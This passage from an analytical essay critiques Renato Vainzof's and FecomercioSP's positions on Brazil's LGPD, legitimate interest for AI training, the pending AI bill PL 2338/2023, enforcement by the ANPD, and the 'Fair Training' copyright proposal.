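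The LGPD does not forbid companies from relying on legitimate interest to process children's data, but the processing must serve the child's best interests. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the ANPD expects companies to show this in a written balancing test. The company must explain what it took the child's interests to be, how it weighed them against its own, and why the risk is not excessive. It is difficult to show that training a general-purpose chatbot serves those interests, since a teenager gains little from having her old posts in the training data.

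In point 25, GT5 calls for even greater care in choosing a legal basis for children's data. Vainzof's conclusion contains no separate rule for children. GT5's text is closer than his to what the regulator had done by then.

### The right to object

Vainzof concludes that legitimate interest, properly applied, does not harm people's rights, because they keep the right to object. But Article 18 lets them object only if the controller has broken the law, as he notes earlier in the same study. He omits this condition in his conclusion and in a passage that follows his summary of CIPL's paper on consent. GT5 copied most of that passage into point 24 but put the condition back.

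Because of this condition, Article 18 gives the restaurant reviewer no right to withdraw her post from the shopping chatbot's training set if the firm passed the balancing test and followed the rest of the law. If the firm broke the law, she could object, but she would have to show the violation, and she probably knows very little about how the firm trained the model. The right therefore does not let her refuse lawful training, as Vainzof's conclusion implies.

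The ANPD has partly made up for this by treating an easy opt-out as one of the safeguards that legitimate interest requires. In the Meta case it criticised the eight steps as a dark pattern, a design that hides information from users, and Data Privacy Brasil welcomed the finding. If the regulator required a simple opt-out for all AI training, people would have roughly the protection that Vainzof describes, but he does not ask for such a rule in his conclusion.

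People would also need to opt out before training starts. Vainzof cites a warning from a 2024 roundtable on AI and privacy that methods for removing data from a trained model are still expensive and at an early stage of research. Meta could give its users 30 days' notice because it had their email addresses. A firm that scrapes strangers' posts usually has no way to contact the people who wrote them, so most of them would never learn that their posts were being used.

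## How does he want the AI bill to fit with the LGPD?

Vainzof wants the AI bill to be a light addition to the LGPD and the other laws that already apply to AI. The bill he wants would set general governance duties, strictest for high-risk systems, and leave enforcement to existing regulators. The Senate's version goes further, mainly by giving people a right to human review.

### Where the bill stands

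The Senate passed PL 2338/2023 in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies has not voted on it. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an immediate vote. The rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still drafting his report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*), and Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). By July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections (Startupi, 2026, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*). On 1 October, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (Senado Notícias, 2026) still described the bill as under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached. There was no news of a vote by early December.

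Meanwhile, the Chamber's science and technology committee has approved two narrower bills. One, on AI and consumers, includes human review of automated decisions, deletion of data and audits against discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The other, PL 6706/25, would amend the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law, to state that data protection rules also apply to data used by AI systems, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*. The LGPD already covers personal data used by AI systems.

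### What the bill would add to Article 20

The Senate's text has two tiers of rights. Anyone who interacts with an AI system would have the right to know they are doing so, whatever the system's risk level. People affected by a high-risk system could also demand an explanation, contest the result and ask for human review. High-risk uses include hiring, admission to education and access to essential services.

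Neither law simply contains the other, as four cases show:

| Situation | Article 20 of the LGPD | Senate's AI bill |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone rejects a job application | Explanation of the criteria, and a review that may be automated | Explanation, contestation and human review |
| A recruiter rejects an applicant after weighing the software's ranking | No right to a review | The same rights, because the bill also covers recommendations and predictions |
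| A shop's software refuses a small instalment plan | Explanation and review | Probably only the general rights, because the use is unlikely to be high-risk |
| Software that manages the power grid cuts off a neighbourhood, using no personal data | No rights | Rights for the affected group, if the system counts as high-risk |

The bill's right to human review depends on the context, the risk and the state of the technology, so a company could argue that a particular case does not need a human reviewer. The right would still restore much of what the 2019 veto removed from the LGPD, but only for the more serious decisions.

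In the first case, the LGPD would require a company to explain its criteria and review the rejection, and the AI bill would require it to explain the result and provide a human reviewer. One reply from an employee with the power to change the outcome could satisfy both laws. Punishment is the harder problem, since two authorities might each fine the company for the same failure.

In its ten-point 2023 paper, *Marco regulatório da IA no Brasil*, FecomercioSP argues that any new system of sanctions would punish the same conduct twice. Its example is discrimination, which the LGPD already forbids and the ANPD can already punish. The worry is fair where the laws overlap, but a rule on which authority acts would deal with it. The worry is a poor reason to reject new sanctions altogether, because in the second and fourth cases Article 20 gives the affected people nothing to enforce.

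### From mandatory duties to soft law

Vainzof's 2021 slides on an earlier AI bill already covered principles, rights and duties for the *use* of AI. That year the federation also sent suggestions on the bill to the deputy Luisa Canziani, asking for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision, and for each sector to make its own rules on risk.

His submission of May 2022 was more demanding. A law made only of principles, he wrote for FecomercioSP, does not ensure that companies assess risks adequately. He listed seven measures that should be mandatory for high-risk systems:

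- an analysis of impacts and risks, with measures to reduce them;
- management of training and test data to prevent discriminatory bias;
- documentation of how the system works and how its makers built it;
- automatic logs of its operation;
- transparency towards people who interact with it;
- transparency about how to interpret its results;
- tests of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Low- and medium-risk systems could follow the market's good practices, perhaps with quality seals. His list of requirements closely follows the European Union's draft AI Act, which the submission cites, but it omits the draft's requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems.

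The 2023 paper states the federation's position, and its credits describe his part as "technical support" to FecomercioSP's digital economy council. But his influence is clear in several passages that repeat, almost word for word, what he told the Senate's commission of jurists on 13 May 2022, according to the transcript in Senado Federal's *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). These include the passages on graded levels of risk, codes of conduct for each sector, and adapting regulation to how companies behave.

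The paper opens with the slogan "regulate the use, and not the technology". It compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which all serve many purposes, and argues that a law should attach duties to what people do with AI. In his testimony, Vainzof had contrasted a customer-service chatbot with facial recognition, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery, which may share techniques but carry very different risks.

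The slogan works well for finished applications but less well for training, because a developer collects data and builds a general-purpose model before anyone knows all its uses. The ANPD's order against Meta concerned that stage. Vainzof's 2026 request for separate rules on collection, training and deployment addresses this problem better than the slogan.

In the same opening point, the federation asks for an approach based on principles, like the Marco Civil, "and less prescriptive, a exemplo da" LGPD. The Portuguese phrase means "following the example of", so the sentence could present the LGPD as a model of light regulation. But the paper goes on to say that the LGPD rightly protects a fundamental right and not a technology, and that different objects need different rules. The sentence therefore makes much better sense if the LGPD is a contrast, with detailed rules for data protection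 and looser ones for AI. The next three points rely on the LGPD as existing law that already covers many uses of AI. The federation thus wants to keep applying the LGPD to AI, but wants the AI bill to be less prescriptive.

The paper also moves away from his 2022 submission. It favours soft law, or non-binding guidance, and says legislation should not specify which uses are risky. The sectors that use AI would assess the risk, and authorities could punish a company that assessed it wrongly or took too little care. The law would still contain minimum governance parameters, but the paper does not repeat the seven mandatory measures.

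However, the change may hurt companies on damages. In 2022 Vainzof wanted them to pay only when they were at fault, while the 2023 paper defends the existing liability rules. Anderson Schreiber, a law professor who spoke at the same Senate hearing, said those rules already lean towards strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for activities that carry more than ordinary risk. If he is right, the law FecomercioSP defends is harsher on companies than the rule Vainzof proposed.

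By January 2025 Vainzof treated the EU AI Act as a cautionary example, calling it excessively prescriptive in his AI case study. He also relies on the TCU, Brazil's federal audit court, which warned in 2024 about the effects of AI regulation on startups and competitiveness. The court's view carries some weight because it does not represent companies, but its warning does not measure the costs. The milder remedy in the 2023 paper, sandboxes and support programmes for small firms, could lighten the burden on startups while keeping the duties for high-risk systems.

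### Who should enforce it

The Senate's bill would make the ANPD coordinator of a national AI governance system. Sector regulators, such as the Central Bank, would keep authority over AI in their own fields, and the ANPD would cover activities that have no regulator. The ANPD had sought a central role, including in the proposals it published in May 2024.

Vainzof told the jurists in 2022 that existing regulators would oversee AI best. He named the ANPD, the consumer secretariat, the competition authority, the Central Bank and several health bodies. He also wanted a council of these regulators, with members from business, universities and civil society, to harmonise their work and give them expert advice. It could sit under the science ministry.

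The 2023 paper keeps this design and argues more sharply against a new AI agency, calling it fiscally irresponsible without clear evidence of need. It points out that the ANPD still lacked the resources for its mission. It still supports having a central government body align terms, standards and good practice across sectors, but does not name one.

Most of this is compatible with the Senate's bill, which creates no new agency and keeps the sector regulators. But the bill puts the ANPD at the centre, while in both texts Vainzof and the federation treat it as one regulator among several. Their point about resources also counts against giving it more work. He returned to the point in his 2026 proposals.

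There are still good reasons to accept the ANPD as coordinator. Systems that judge people usually process personal data, so the ANPD will have to examine many of them even if another body coordinates. It can also investigate and punish, while a council under a ministry would depend on a government that uses AI itself. Rejected job applicants would also have somewhere to complain, which matters because none of the regulators Vainzof named in 2022 specialises in employment.

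Data Privacy Brasil, the advocacy group that later supported the order against Meta, thought other issues were more pressing than the choice of authority. Its representative, Rafael Zanatta, spoke just before Vainzof at the hearing. He wanted several bodies to share the work, but said the country first had to agree on what behaviour the law should change, and also had to give civil society the means to take part.

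Zanatta disagreed with Vainzof mainly over self-regulation. He argued that AI has nothing like medicine's long professional history or established duties towards patients, so codes of conduct are only a crutch. He was also wary of responsive regulation, which starts with dialogue and turns to penalties if dialogue fails, because companies can more easily capture the process through lobbying where civil society is poorly funded.

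Vainzof recommended that approach minutes later, arguing that persuasion usually costs less and creates less distrust. His version of self-regulation has more public control than the kind Zanatta criticised. The law would set minimum duties, sector bodies would turn them into codes, and public authorities would assess the codes and the bodies that monitor them. But the authorities would need enough staff to do this, and the federation says the ANPD has too few.

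### "Fair Training" and personal data

On 9 September 2025 Vainzof took a proposal on copyright to the Chamber of Deputies. His slides, *IA generativa e direitos autorais*, identify him as FecomercioSP's consultant. He calls the bill's copyright rules restrictive and warns that they could make training too expensive for startups, drive AI centres abroad and make models less accurate.

His alternative, "Fair Training", would let developers train on material publicly available online unless the rights holder has opted out. Rights holders who opt out could sell licences. Developers would publish summaries of the types of material they used, and courts would deal with infringement when a model's output copies a work. Two of these ideas come from Europe. Its copyright law lets rights holders opt out of text and data mining, and its AI Act, which he has criticised, requires summaries of training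 data.

Vainzof argues on technical grounds that training extracts statistical patterns and does not normally store works. Text is converted into numbers that place "king" close to "queen" and far from "banana". He cites research that estimates the memory of GPT-type models at about 3.6 bits per parameter (a number the model learns), and concludes that a model can store some exact fragments but not whole books.

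That conclusion doesn't follow from the figure. A model with eight billion parameters could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, which is enough for thousands of books in plain text. The figure shows that a model cannot memorise all of a much larger training set, but that limit does little to protect personal data. An eleven-digit taxpayer number takes only about 37 bits, which roughly ten parameters could hold. Vainzof also says that memorisation mostly affects rare content, and the details of a private person's life are often rare.

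The slides do not mention personal data or the LGPD. Copyright and the LGPD protect different people. If a developer buys a licence for a photographer's wedding pictures, the licence covers the copyright. The couple and their guests are the data subjects, though, so the developer still needs a legal basis to process images of them. If a picture reveals their religion, legitimate interest cannot be that basis.

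Conversely, if the couple agree to the use of their images, the photographer can still object to the copying. A spreadsheet of customers' names and debts may not be protected by copyright, even though it consists almost entirely of personal data.

"Fair Training" would therefore do nothing to solve the problem of scraped posts. Oddly, an author could keep her essay out of a training set just by opting out, but would have a much narrower right to object to the use of her personal data. A single opt-out for both would be simpler to use, but the slides do not propose one.

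The copyright rules were still disputed in 2026. At a debate in August, specialists and government representatives said the law should protect journalism and authors without blocking innovation, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026).

### What existing law may miss

The main objection to relying on existing law is that AI can harm people without processing data about them, or harm a group without any one member being able to prove much. For example, a supermarket chain's software might use total sales by district to decide where to deliver, and stop serving a poor neighbourhood. The LGPD would not apply because the software used no personal data, and no resident would have received a decision that she could ask the chain to review.

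Caitlin Mulholland, a law professor at the 2022 hearing, said harm from AI is mainly collective because the systems rely on bulk data. Zanatta similarly criticised the focus on individual consumers and their choices.

Vainzof's texts contain a reasonable reply. The 2023 paper relies on the Constitution, the Civil Code, the consumer code and sector rules as well as the LGPD, and it says that existing liability law protects both collective and individual rights. The residents might therefore have a claim under consumer law.

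A stronger answer is in his 2022 submission, whose seven measures do not depend on personal data and would make a company look for discriminatory effects before they harm anyone. When he testified, he also gave examples of group harm, including a hiring system that favoured men and a New Zealand passport checker that rejected some applicants of Asian descent because it classified their eyes as closed.

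This reply depends on mandatory duties that the 2023 paper no longer spells out. Even in 2022, those duties covered only high-risk systems, and delivery software probably would not have counted as one. The residents would have to rely on the chain's voluntary good practice or go to court.
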